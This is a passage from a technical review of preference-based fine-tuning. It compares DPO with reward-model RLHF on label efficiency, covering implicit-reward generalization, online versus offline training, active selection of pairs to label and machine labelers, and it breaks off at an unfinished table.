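One proposed cause of the gap is that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate on prompts and answers unlike those in the labels. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies on the same preference data, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They checked how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score.

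On new pairs from the same dataset, the ordinary reward model and the implicit reward did about equally well, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the ordinary reward model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. Across five kinds of change in the data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at worst.

Lin and colleagues separated the possible causes with two controlled tests. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, so the prompts changed. In the second, they kept the same kind of prompts but had Llama 3 8B write the answers and GPT-4 label them. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model in both tests.

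The news result does not necessarily conflict with Rafailov and colleagues' finding that their DPO policy wrote better news summaries than their PPO policy. A policy can write good summaries without being good at scoring summaries it didn't write, and that PPO policy may have been a poor one. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found no difference, while Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models did better there too.

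According to Shi and colleagues, the later paper *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that DPO learned the reward less well in newer models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama), on both UltraFeedback and a mathematics dataset.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether this affects the final policy. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts without new human labels. The new answers were labelled by an ordinary reward model in one version and by the DPO policy's implicit reward in the other. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each policy's answers to GPT-4's, after a correction for length.

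| Stage | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| After DPO | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| After the first round | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| After the second round | 13.9% | 11.1% |

Both versions used the same original preference data, but the ordinary reward model improved DPO's result by 3.8 percentage points, compared with only 1.0 for the implicit reward. As in Swamy and colleagues' summarization trial, a separate reward model produced better results from the same labels.

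Xu and colleagues suggest a related explanation and illustrate it with three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting policy produces A and B half the time each and never produces C. The only label ranks A above B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the policy stops producing B, however the policy splits the probability between A and C. A policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore fits the label perfectly, although nobody has judged C. PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty rules out any answer that the starting policy never gives.

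The argument is weaker for real language models because they give every answer some probability. If C started with even a tiny probability, a reward model could fit the same label while giving C an enormous score, and PPO could then arrive at the same bad policy. In practice, the methods differ because PPO generates answers as it trains and applies the KL penalty to them, whereas DPO's loss covers only the answers in its dataset. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled answer from 11% to 23%. PPO kept such answers unlikely, even though its reward model had also overrated some of them.

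A reward model also lets the policy train on prompts that have no labelled answers. Ivison and colleagues raised accuracy on the test questions of a school mathematics benchmark from 46% to 62% by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the benchmark's training half. However, unfamiliar prompts helped little when the reward model was smaller, and adding mathematics and coding prompts to general training didn't improve the overall average.

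### Overoptimization without a reward model

Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in DPO and two other direct methods, IPO and SLiC, for models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, consistently across different limits on the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues had earlier wondered whether overoptimization explained a slight decline late in training in their dialogue results.

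Gao and colleagues found that a policy trained against a learned reward can improve and then get worse, and DPO's implicit reward is also learned from a limited set of labels. A trial that stops both methods after a fixed number of steps could therefore compare one near its best with the other well past it. Plotting results over a range of KL divergences, as Rafailov and colleagues did for film reviews, avoids this problem.

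The peak can also depend on the skill tested. When Ivison and colleagues kept training with PPO, scores on a chat benchmark kept rising, while scores for mathematics and for following precise instructions fell.

### Computing cost and tuning

DPO's clearest advantage is that it is simpler and takes less computing power. PPO also needs a reward model, newly generated text, and a value model, which estimates the eventual reward of an unfinished answer. Ivison and colleagues say PPO takes significantly more computing power to run, although they didn't measure the difference. If DPO can match PPO with only one and a half to three times as many labels, a team with cheap labels and little computing power could reasonably collect more labels and use DPO.

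PPO can also fail in more ways, as Xu and colleagues showed on programming problems, using automatic tests instead of human labels. They started with a 34-billion-parameter model that solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts.

| Training method | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% |
| PPO with rescaled learning signals | 38.1% |
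| The same, with larger batches | 42.3% |
| The same, with a reference policy that slowly follows the new one | 44.4% |

A team that tried only basic PPO would have concluded that DPO was far better. Tuning mattered much less for dialogue, where the same three changes raised PPO's score from 0.706 to 0.718. Basic PPO was already well ahead of DPO's 0.611, so the extra tuning doesn't explain PPO's lead.

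A better training recipe can also improve DPO a great deal. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the first words of an answer strongly affect the rest, but DPO's implicit reward gives them no extra weight. They therefore shorten the longer answer in each pair to the other's length and keep the original label. In their check on UltraFeedback, the better answer was still the better one after shortening 91% of the time.

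With about 61,000 pairs from that dataset, the change raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 12.9% to 24.7% for a Mistral model and from 16.9% to 28.4% for a Llama 3 model. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare these policies with RLHF, so it's unclear whether the change closed the gap. But the gains required no new labels, so it's risky to blame a method's poor result on the number of labels it received.

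### Different judges, different winners

The instructions given to a judge can also change which method wins. People comparing summaries from Rafailov and colleagues' DPO and PPO policies preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the uncertainty is about six points either way. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the instructions also asked for concision. The researchers used the second set of instructions for their main results because GPT-4's judgments were then closer to the human ones.

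Length also affects other comparisons. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, Xiao and colleagues' shortened pairs raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 65.9% to 70.4%. Without the correction, the win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%, and the score on another chat benchmark fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. The model trained on the shortened pairs gave answers about a fifth shorter, so whether it was an improvement depends on how the judge treats length.

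Comparing each policy with a third set of answers can hide a difference that a direct comparison reveals. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue trial, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 57% of the time, and DPO's 55% of the time. In the direct comparison, PPO led DPO 42% to 30%.

Predicting a policy's quality from a reward model's accuracy is even less reliable. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tuned a language model with several reward models and let users of Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, judge the results. Among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse policies. Much of the evidence against DPO's implicit reward is also about accuracy on test pairs, so it may not show how good the policies are. Lin and colleagues' experiment with iterative DPO is more informative because it compares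 the policies' own answers.

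## Collecting labels during training and choosing what to label

A label is more useful when it compares outputs that the current policy would produce, and when its answer is hard to predict from earlier labels. Researchers at Google DeepMind combined both ideas in 2026 and, in a simulation, matched ordinary RLHF with less than a tenth of the labels. Their method uses a reward model, and their best version without one did much worse. Other methods without a reward model have also needed fewer labels, typically about half as many, when they selected which comparisons to label.

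### Fresh outputs, old labels

In offline training, people label a fixed set of outputs once. In online training, the policy keeps generating new outputs, but a reward model often scores them instead of a person, so an online method doesn't necessarily use new human labels.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training using IPO, a direct loss similar to DPO's. An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled four public datasets of human comparisons, and the offline policy trained on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, the researchers first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs. A preference model compares two answers directly and predicts which one wins, instead of scoring each separately. This model then labelled 128,000 new pairs of answers that the policy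 generated during training (32 pairs in each of 4,000 steps), with no extra gold labels.

The online policies generally did better than the offline ones at the same KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried many settings for the offline policies and only one for the online policies, so better tuning doesn't explain the gap.

They then tested whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of answers. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. In the original order, these pairs would have reproduced the online policy exactly. Training on the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, but it came close to the online result on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. So it seems to matter that a policy is trained on a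 pair of answers at about the time when it would produce them itself.

Training on better answers didn't close the gap either. An offline policy trained on pairs written by the finished online policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs from the starting policy worked better, presumably because they were closer to what the policy being trained would write.

When used to judge the original pairs, the offline policies picked the winner 60% to 70% of the time, while the online policies did no better than chance. The online policies still wrote better answers, so accuracy on test pairs was again a poor guide to a policy's quality.

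For label efficiency, the experiment supports the learned judge as much as it supports fresh outputs, like Swamy and colleagues' two-stage trial on summaries.

### When a policy's own outputs are poor material

Fresh outputs don't help every model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues trained three language models with DPO on either answers from the public UltraFeedback dataset or each model's own answers. The same automatic judge labelled both kinds of pairs. The table shows length-corrected win rates on a chat benchmark.

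| Model | Before this round | After training on the dataset's answers | After training on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, after one round on the dataset's answers | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama improved three times as much with its own answers. Zephyr improved less than half as much with its own in the first round, but about four times as much in the second. Phi-2 got slightly worse. These ratios compare gains in win rate, so they don't mean that Llama needed a third of the labels.

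Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. At first, the policy has learned little about the preferences and needs varied answers, which it can't yet produce. Later it benefits more from good answers, and its own are good enough to learn from. D3PO's hand experiment had a similar problem, because some groups contained only deformed hands. A team with a weak starting policy might therefore do better to label other models' outputs first.

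### Asking where the reward models disagree

The other way to get more from each label is to choose which pairs of answers people compare. Suppose 100 reward models all fit the labels collected so far. For one pair, every model predicts a 50% chance that answer A wins. For another, half predict 90% and half predict 10%.

The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so a single reward model couldn't distinguish them. But when all the models predict 50%, a label gives no information about which model is right. If half of them predict a 90% chance that A wins and half predict 10%, a label provides about 0.53 bits, and a win for A makes the models that predicted 90% nine times as credible as the others. How much the predictions vary between models is therefore a better guide to what to label than how close their average is to 50%.

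In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested several ways to use this. They left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged and trained only a reward model, which picked the best of 100 answers to each prompt. A second reward model, based on the much larger Gemini Pro, simulated the human choices. Two simulated labels for the same pair of answers agreed only 62% of the time on average, close to the 63% that Banerjee and colleagues cite for the human labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

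The researchers compared these ways of picking two of the 100 answers for labeling:

- **Passive exploration** takes two answers at random.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favours answers with high predicted rewards, using a single reward model.
- **Infomax** uses an ensemble of ten small reward models and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks one of the ten models at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then repeats this until it has a different answer to compare.

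Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about 3,000 labels to reach the quality that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell well behind, perhaps because it kept collecting information about answers already known to be bad, which doesn't help a policy that will never give them.

Every method's win rate eventually levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed this to the small size of the reward models, which added only a layer or two to a frozen network. They hoped the advantage would reach several orders of magnitude with billions of labels, but they ran no experiment near that size.

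### Google DeepMind's online algorithm

The same group took the idea much further two years later. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the language model as well as the reward model, after every 64 labels. Their policy was a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences. Each cycle works like this:

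1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts.
2. For every possible pair among the 16 responses, an ensemble of 100 small networks predicts which response would win. The pair with the most variable predictions goes to the labeler.
3. The 64 choices update the main reward model and the ensemble.
4. The reward model's predictions update the policy, which then writes the responses for the next cycle.

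Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so the labeler judges fewer than 1% of the possible comparisons. Step 2 chooses the pair

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'} \ \text{Var}_z\big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y) - r_z(x,y')\big)\big]$$

where r_z is the reward according to member z of the ensemble. Training 100 full reward models would be far too expensive, so the members share one large network and differ only in their final layers, or heads. Each head adds the output of a small network that learns to that of a random network that never changes. The random networks make the heads disagree at the start, and the labels gradually bring them together on the kinds of responses that people have compared. All the heads together add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

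One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The ensemble's predictions varied least for the responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair that random selection can easily pick even though labeling it would add almost no useful information. The predictions varied most for "positive" and "Neutral", where the label shows which answer is right.

In step 4, the policy changes the probability of a response y in proportion to

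$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where p is the reward model's predicted chance that y beats y′. Each pair enters twice, once in each order. If the reward model gives y a 70% chance, then without the last term y gets a push of +0.2 and y′ gets −0.2. The researchers call ε an affirmative nudge. If it were 0.02, the pushes would be +0.22 and −0.18.

Without this small nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or learning more slowly avoided the worst of it, but both gave lower win rates than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. Making the losing response less likely may also make similar, better responses less likely. In all of the experiments by Tang and colleagues, training lowered the probability of the dataset's winning responses, and a constant upward push would counteract that.

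A KL penalty also limits each update by keeping the policy close to a running average of its recent versions, instead of the usual reference, the policy from before tuning. The policy can therefore change a lot, as long as it changes gradually.

### Less than a tenth of the labels

The researchers had 200,000 training prompts on subjects including writing, coding, mathematics and science. They simulated the labels with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn its scores for each pair of responses into a probability, then drew the winner at random according to that probability, so the labels contained noise. The same simulator compared each tuned policy with the untuned one on 1,000 new prompts.

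They tested four algorithms, all with reward models and policies of about the same size:

| Algorithm | Responses that the labeler compares | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | From the untuned policy | Reward model first, then policy |
| Periodic RLHF | From the latest policy, refreshed every 25,600 labels | Both start again from scratch each time |
| Online RLHF | Two at random from the current policy | Both, every 64 labels |
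| Information-directed exploration | The most informative pair from the current policy | Both, every 64 labels |

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The other two methods also did much better than offline RLHF. Asghari and colleagues show the four results as curves and don't state how much of the tenfold reduction in labels comes from fresh outputs and how much from choosing which pairs to label.

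Offline RLHF is a fairly weak baseline because it collects no labels on the policy's improved outputs. A team that already collects new labels as its model improves, as Meta did for Llama 2, is closer to the periodic version and can expect a less than tenfold reduction in labels.

The simulation is also simpler than human labeling in some ways. Every choice comes from one consistent reward function, unlike the choices of a group of people, and follows the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes. The simulator also both supplied the labels and judged the results, so a policy that learned to exploit its errors would have received a higher win rate. The researchers made the simulator's preferences harder to learn by using a simulator much larger than the policy, but this doesn't introduce disagreement between people or check the results independently.

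### The projected thousandfold gain

The abstract also predicts that 1 million labels would do the work of 1 billion offline ones. Nobody ran an experiment of that size. The prediction comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate after n labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here a is the number of labels at which the policy wins half its comparisons with the untuned policy, and b measures how quickly it improves with more labels. Each doubling of the labels multiplies the share of comparisons the policy loses by 2^(−b), so if b = 0.2, that share falls by about 13%.

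To find how many offline labels equal n labels collected online, set the two win rates equal:

$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{online}}}\right)^{b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}}$$

The saving stays constant as the number of labels grows if b is the same online and offline, and increases if b is larger online. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at 1 million, b must be about 2.2 times as large online as offline. The result is very sensitive to this ratio. From the same tenfold saving, a ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230 times at 1 million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500 times.

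The projection also assumes that the curves keep their shape far outside the data. It uses 1 million online labels, at least five times as many as any run in the experiment, and 1 billion offline labels, which is 5,000 times as many. The formula implies that both policies would eventually win every comparison, but every curve levelled off in the group's 2024 experiments. A 100% win rate is also unattainable with real people, since some will prefer the other style of answer. If the offline curve levelled off first, no number of offline labels would match the online policy, and the ratio would be meaningless. If the online curve levelled off first, the saving would be smaller than projected.

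The tenfold saving is more useful for planning a budget because it was measured, though with simulated labels. The thousandfold saving is a guess based on the shape of two curves.

### Online training without a reward model

Asghari and colleagues also tried to update the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. They plot their best result but don't name the method that produced it. It was somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF with a reward model.

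This is one of the most direct comparisons available of the two approaches, because both versions could collect fresh labels on the policy's latest outputs. A method without a reward model beat one with a reward model when only the first had fresh labels, so the timing of the labels can matter more than whether a method uses a reward model. But when both had fresh labels, using a reward model was a clear advantage.

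The likely reason is again that a reward model can score responses that nobody has judged. In online RLHF, the policy writes 16 responses to each of the 64 labelled prompts and to each of 64 further prompts. That makes 2,048 responses for 64 labels, or 32 per label. The reward model scores all of them and finds the best and worst for each prompt. The policy then learns from 256 different pairs, of which the labeler has seen at most 64. Over 20,000 labels, the reward model would score about 640,000 responses.

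A direct method that trains only on judged pairs gets none of this, and it also has to learn from each noisy choice as it comes. If people prefer a certain response 70% of the time, 30% of the labels push the policy the wrong way. A reward model that has learned from many similar pairs can predict close to 70% every time, so the policy always gets a small push in the right direction.

But the experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because removing the reward model takes away the unlabelled responses, the choice of extreme pairs and the smoothing of noise all at once. Asghari and colleagues don't report a test that would separate them, such as keeping the reward model but training the policy only on pairs that the labeler had judged. If the result then fell to the level of the direct method, the unlabelled responses would be the main cause of the difference.

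The researchers developed all their algorithms by trial and error, and because they specialise in reward models with uncertainty estimates, they may be better at building those than direct methods. They acknowledge this, describing the direct result as the best they were able to obtain. Other groups have got better results from direct methods than the first users did. For example, Xiao and colleagues improved DPO by adding a length correction.

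### Direct methods that choose their own questions

Several groups have added active selection to DPO and similar methods. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used the policy to generate two answers to each of 2,000 to 4,000 prompts, then had GPT-4 label only 128 of the pairs. They retrained the policy from its starting point on all the labels so far and repeated the process. GPT-4 also judged the results.

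Their best simple rule was to pick the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which are the pairs where the policy is most confident. This looks like the opposite of asking about uncertain pairs. The idea is to catch confident mistakes, because DPO learns most from those. Its loss gives each pair a weight of

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward. If the policy favours the wrong answer by 3, the weight is 0.95. If it favours the right answer by 3, the weight is 0.05, and the label is nearly wasted. The rule therefore works only if the policy is often confidently wrong. When the researchers checked the selected pairs, they found many such mistakes.

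The table shows win rates, averaged over nine runs, for small models with about 800 million parameters. Film reviews are compared with the untuned policy's output, and Reddit summaries with human-written ones.

| Task | Labels | Random pairs | Most confident pairs | Most confident pairs, from prompts with varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
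| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

Selected and random labels perform almost the same for the first 128 labels. This is expected, because an untuned policy has an implicit reward of zero for every answer, so its confidence is the same for every pair. After that, 512 selected labels did slightly better on film reviews than 768 random ones. On summaries, 256 selected labels equalled 512 random ones, though the standard errors are about one point. Random selection therefore needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many labels for similar results. Both methods used fresh outputs, so the saving comes only from the choice of pairs.

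*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) introduces ADPO, a method that collects a label only when the policy is uncertain about a pair. Otherwise, it uses the policy's own prediction as the label. On a dataset of about 62,000 pairs, ADPO matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels, scoring 0.35 percentage points higher on a set of public benchmarks.

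These two methods treat pairs on which the policy is confident in opposite ways. Muldrew and colleagues collect a label in case the policy is wrong, while ADPO collects no label and reinforces the policy's existing preference. Both saved about half the labels, so it is hard to argue that either rule correctly defines an informative pair. The tasks and models also differed, and these papers don't compare the two rules under the same conditions.

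Ji and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of labels, for a simplified version of their method in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Let Δ be the smallest difference in reward between the best answer to any prompt and an answer that isn't the best. The number of labels is then at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. It doesn't grow with the number of prompts that the policy handles, because at some point the method knows enough to stop asking. With 10 features and a difference of 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 labels, and halving the difference raises that to 40,000. Real prompts often have two answers that are almost equally good, so Δ can be tiny and the limit enormous.

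A third approach changes what the policy writes. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) adds a bonus to iterative DPO that encourages the policy to explore. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 tuned this way did better on chat benchmarks than one trained without the bonus, and about as well as a public model trained on four times as much data. A preference model supplied all the labels. The public model's developers generated eight answers per prompt and used the best and worst, while this method generated two. The fourfold difference may therefore be in answers generated rather than judgements made, so it shouldn't be budgeted as a fourfold saving in human labels.

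Other groups use active selection to train the judge or to build a dataset. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its method needs 33% to 68% fewer labels on two human datasets. It also notes that simpler methods often pick many nearly identical prompts of a kind the preference model is uncertain about, so its method also looks for prompts that differ from one another. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and report equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

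| Method | What it trains | What it asks about | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Policy, directly | Pairs where the policy is most confident | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Ji and colleagues | Policy, directly | Pairs where the policy is uncertain | About 2 times |
| *Exploratory Preference Optimization* | Policy, directly | Outputs from a policy rewarded for exploring | 4 times less data, possibly not labels |
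| *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* | Preference model | Uncertain pairs from varied prompts | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Dataset for later tuning | Pairs with a large predicted quality gap | Up to 6 times |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model and policy | Pairs on which an ensemble disagrees | Over 10 times |

The last figure is the largest partly because it reflects the combined effect of fresh outputs and selection, compared with a fully offline method. Most of the other figures reflect selection alone. Asghari and colleagues say earlier exploration methods reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts than their own. Those methods include *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das and colleagues, 2024), which applies active learning to preference-based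 training, and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), which steers the policy towards outputs whose rewards are uncertain. Asghari and colleagues also call *ActiveDPO* (2026) promising work on updating a policy without a reward model, but their own attempts to do this weren't competitive.

Active selection reduced the number of labels needed for both direct methods and reward models, by similar proportions where the experiments were similar.

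### Working at the speed of human labelers

Collecting labels during training takes longer with people than with a simulator, which answers instantly. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels take about 312 rounds, and each round has to wait for the one before. If a label takes a minute and 64 people work at the same time, the labeling takes a little over five hours, plus the time for the updates. One person working alone would need more than 330 hours, and the training computers would be idle for most of that time. A company with a popular chatbot could collect the labels from its users, but a small team would probably have to collect larger batches and update less often.

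Larger batches may do little harm, because training can apparently tolerate labels that are a little out of date. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the online pairs slightly, the policy did as well as before, and it got worse only when they shuffled them more. Labels go out of date sooner when the policy changes faster, and an algorithm that learns more from each label will also change the policy faster.

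Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, select all the pairs in advance because they consider it impractical to wait for each label before choosing the next pair. Their method represents each answer as a list of numbers and picks pairs whose differences point in as many directions as possible. Comparing two excellent answers that resemble each other shows little about what people value in general, so comparing an excellent answer with a very different, weaker one can be more informative.

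For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, Scheid and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. But worst-case guarantees can understate how well a method does on an easy problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier active methods on these grounds and gives a guarantee that depends on how hard the particular problem is. Selecting everything in advance also loses the benefit of labeling new outputs that the model produces during training.

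Researchers have continued to propose exploration methods since Google DeepMind's March 2026 paper. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, May 2026) argues that existing exploration bonuses are hard to estimate from few labels, so a policy can give up too early on kinds of answers it has barely tried. Zhang instead calculates the bonus from past comparisons and reports better sample efficiency than strong baselines. The algorithm is different from Google DeepMind's, and the paper doesn't test the tenfold saving.

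That result would be hard to replicate exactly because its prompts come from Google's internal collection, and Asghari and colleagues write that they didn't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. Another team could still test the main claim with a public model and human labelers. At $1 per label, the online method's 20,000 labels would cost $20,000, and the 200,000 needed for the offline comparison would cost $200,000. A cheaper version could compare 2,000 online labels with 20,000 offline ones, and could include a direct method with the same 2,000.

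## Machine labels and pretrained reward models in place of human labels

Developers can avoid collecting most new human labels if an existing model judges the outputs, or if they start from a model that already judges well. Both approaches work with and without a separate reward model, so they don't show whether training without one needs fewer labels. The existing models also depend on earlier human judgements, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them.

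### Another model as the labeler

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an early comparison, tested whether a language model could replace human labelers. Google's researchers gave PaLM 2 Large a text and two responses and asked which response was better. The label was the probabilities the model assigned to the answers "1" and "2", so it could be 60/40 instead of a plain choice. Language models sometimes favour a response because of its position, so the researchers asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, tuned a policy against each, and had people judge the outputs.

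| Human verdict | Human labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting policy's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless (64% before tuning) | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds together was no better than training on human labels alone.

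PaLM 2 Large matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, which the researchers compare with the 73% to 77% agreement between people on the same project. But they tested the model only on pairs where the human labeler was highly confident, which are presumably easier. Its best agreement with human choices on helpfulness was 69%. A much smaller version of PaLM 2 matched only 63% of the summary choices, yet people preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting policy 68% of the time. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs can apparently average out a lot of random error in the labels.

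Adding more labels doesn't average out errors that are all in the same direction. If a judge favours long answers, more of its labels will only reinforce that preference. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* warns that policies can inherit and amplify a judge's biases, and recommends trained human experts for fields such as medicine and law.

How well a machine judge matches people depends on the judge and the subject. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) tested several language models on pairs of answers to patients' questions from one medical field. GPT-4o picked the preferred answer 81% of the time, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 51%, about the same as guessing. Llama had scored 65% on RewardBench, so a judge that is passable on general questions can do badly on specialised ones. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. For images, *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter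 Qwen model that reads both pictures and text matched human choices on about 80% of pairs. CLIP, which measures how well a picture fits its caption, matched about 50%.

A judge's biases are hard to notice when the test labels come from a similar judge. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model meant to capture authentic human preferences, but it uses the UltraFeedback dataset, which GPT-4 scored. In the medical researchers' wider tests, GPT-4o's 72% accuracy on UltraFeedback measures its agreement with GPT-4, another OpenAI model, rather than with people.

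### A public reward model that labels fresh outputs

Training on a policy's new outputs usually requires new human labels, which most academic groups can't afford. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoided this expense by training a reward model on ten public preference datasets and using it to label new outputs from a policy trained with DPO. This method is called iterative DPO, and Xu and colleagues also tested it. In each of three rounds, the policy generated 16 responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each prompt became a training pair.

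The policy therefore learned from up to 60,000 new pairs with no new human labels. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two chat benchmarks that use language models as judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Three rounds, new reward model | 31.3% | 29.1% |
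| The same, with a penalty for length | 38.1% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds, older reward model (UltraRM-13B) | 20.7% | 24.3% |

The gain over offline DPO doesn't come only from fresh outputs, because the two policies also learned from different judges. The offline policy was trained on Nectar, a different set of machine-labelled pairs.

Changing the reward model affected AlpacaEval scores more than moving from offline to iterative training did. UltraRM's scores correlated more with answer length (0.19 on average, against 0.06 for the new reward model), and the policy trained on its labels wrote answers about 14% longer. Subtracting a penalty for each character from the new model's scores shortened the answers by 42%, which raised the score on the length-corrected benchmark and lowered it on the uncorrected one.

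Dong and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the method works because a reward model usually generalizes better than a policy. This fits later evidence from Swamy and colleagues, whose policies improved when a reward model trained on the same human labels ranked new summaries. It also fits an earlier result that Dong and colleagues cite, in which a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters successfully guided a much larger policy. If the conjecture is right, the public labels contain information that DPO can't easily extract, and a reward model can apply it to outputs that nobody has judged.

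### A small dataset with many judgements behind it

Teams can also train a good reward model on fewer pairs by choosing pairs and checking labels more carefully. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released 10,681 pairs of responses, far fewer than in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly.

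The NVIDIA team grouped its prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them, with extra weight on the most complex prompts. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a weighted kappa of 0.47 to 0.71 after the team clarified the instructions and kept only the three ratings that agreed best. Removing responses that annotators still disagreed on raised the kappa to 0.79. Altogether, the team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations.

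The dataset's small size saves computing time for everyone who uses it, but its 10,681 pairs took far more than 10,681 human judgements. The pairs contain 21,362 responses, each with three sets of ratings, for a total of about 64,000 sets. If those are half of what people produced, they produced around 128,000 sets, each covering five qualities.

The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four public datasets. The last row shows the chat version of that model, used as a judge without any reward-model training.

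| Training data | RewardBench | Older preference tests |
|---|---|---|
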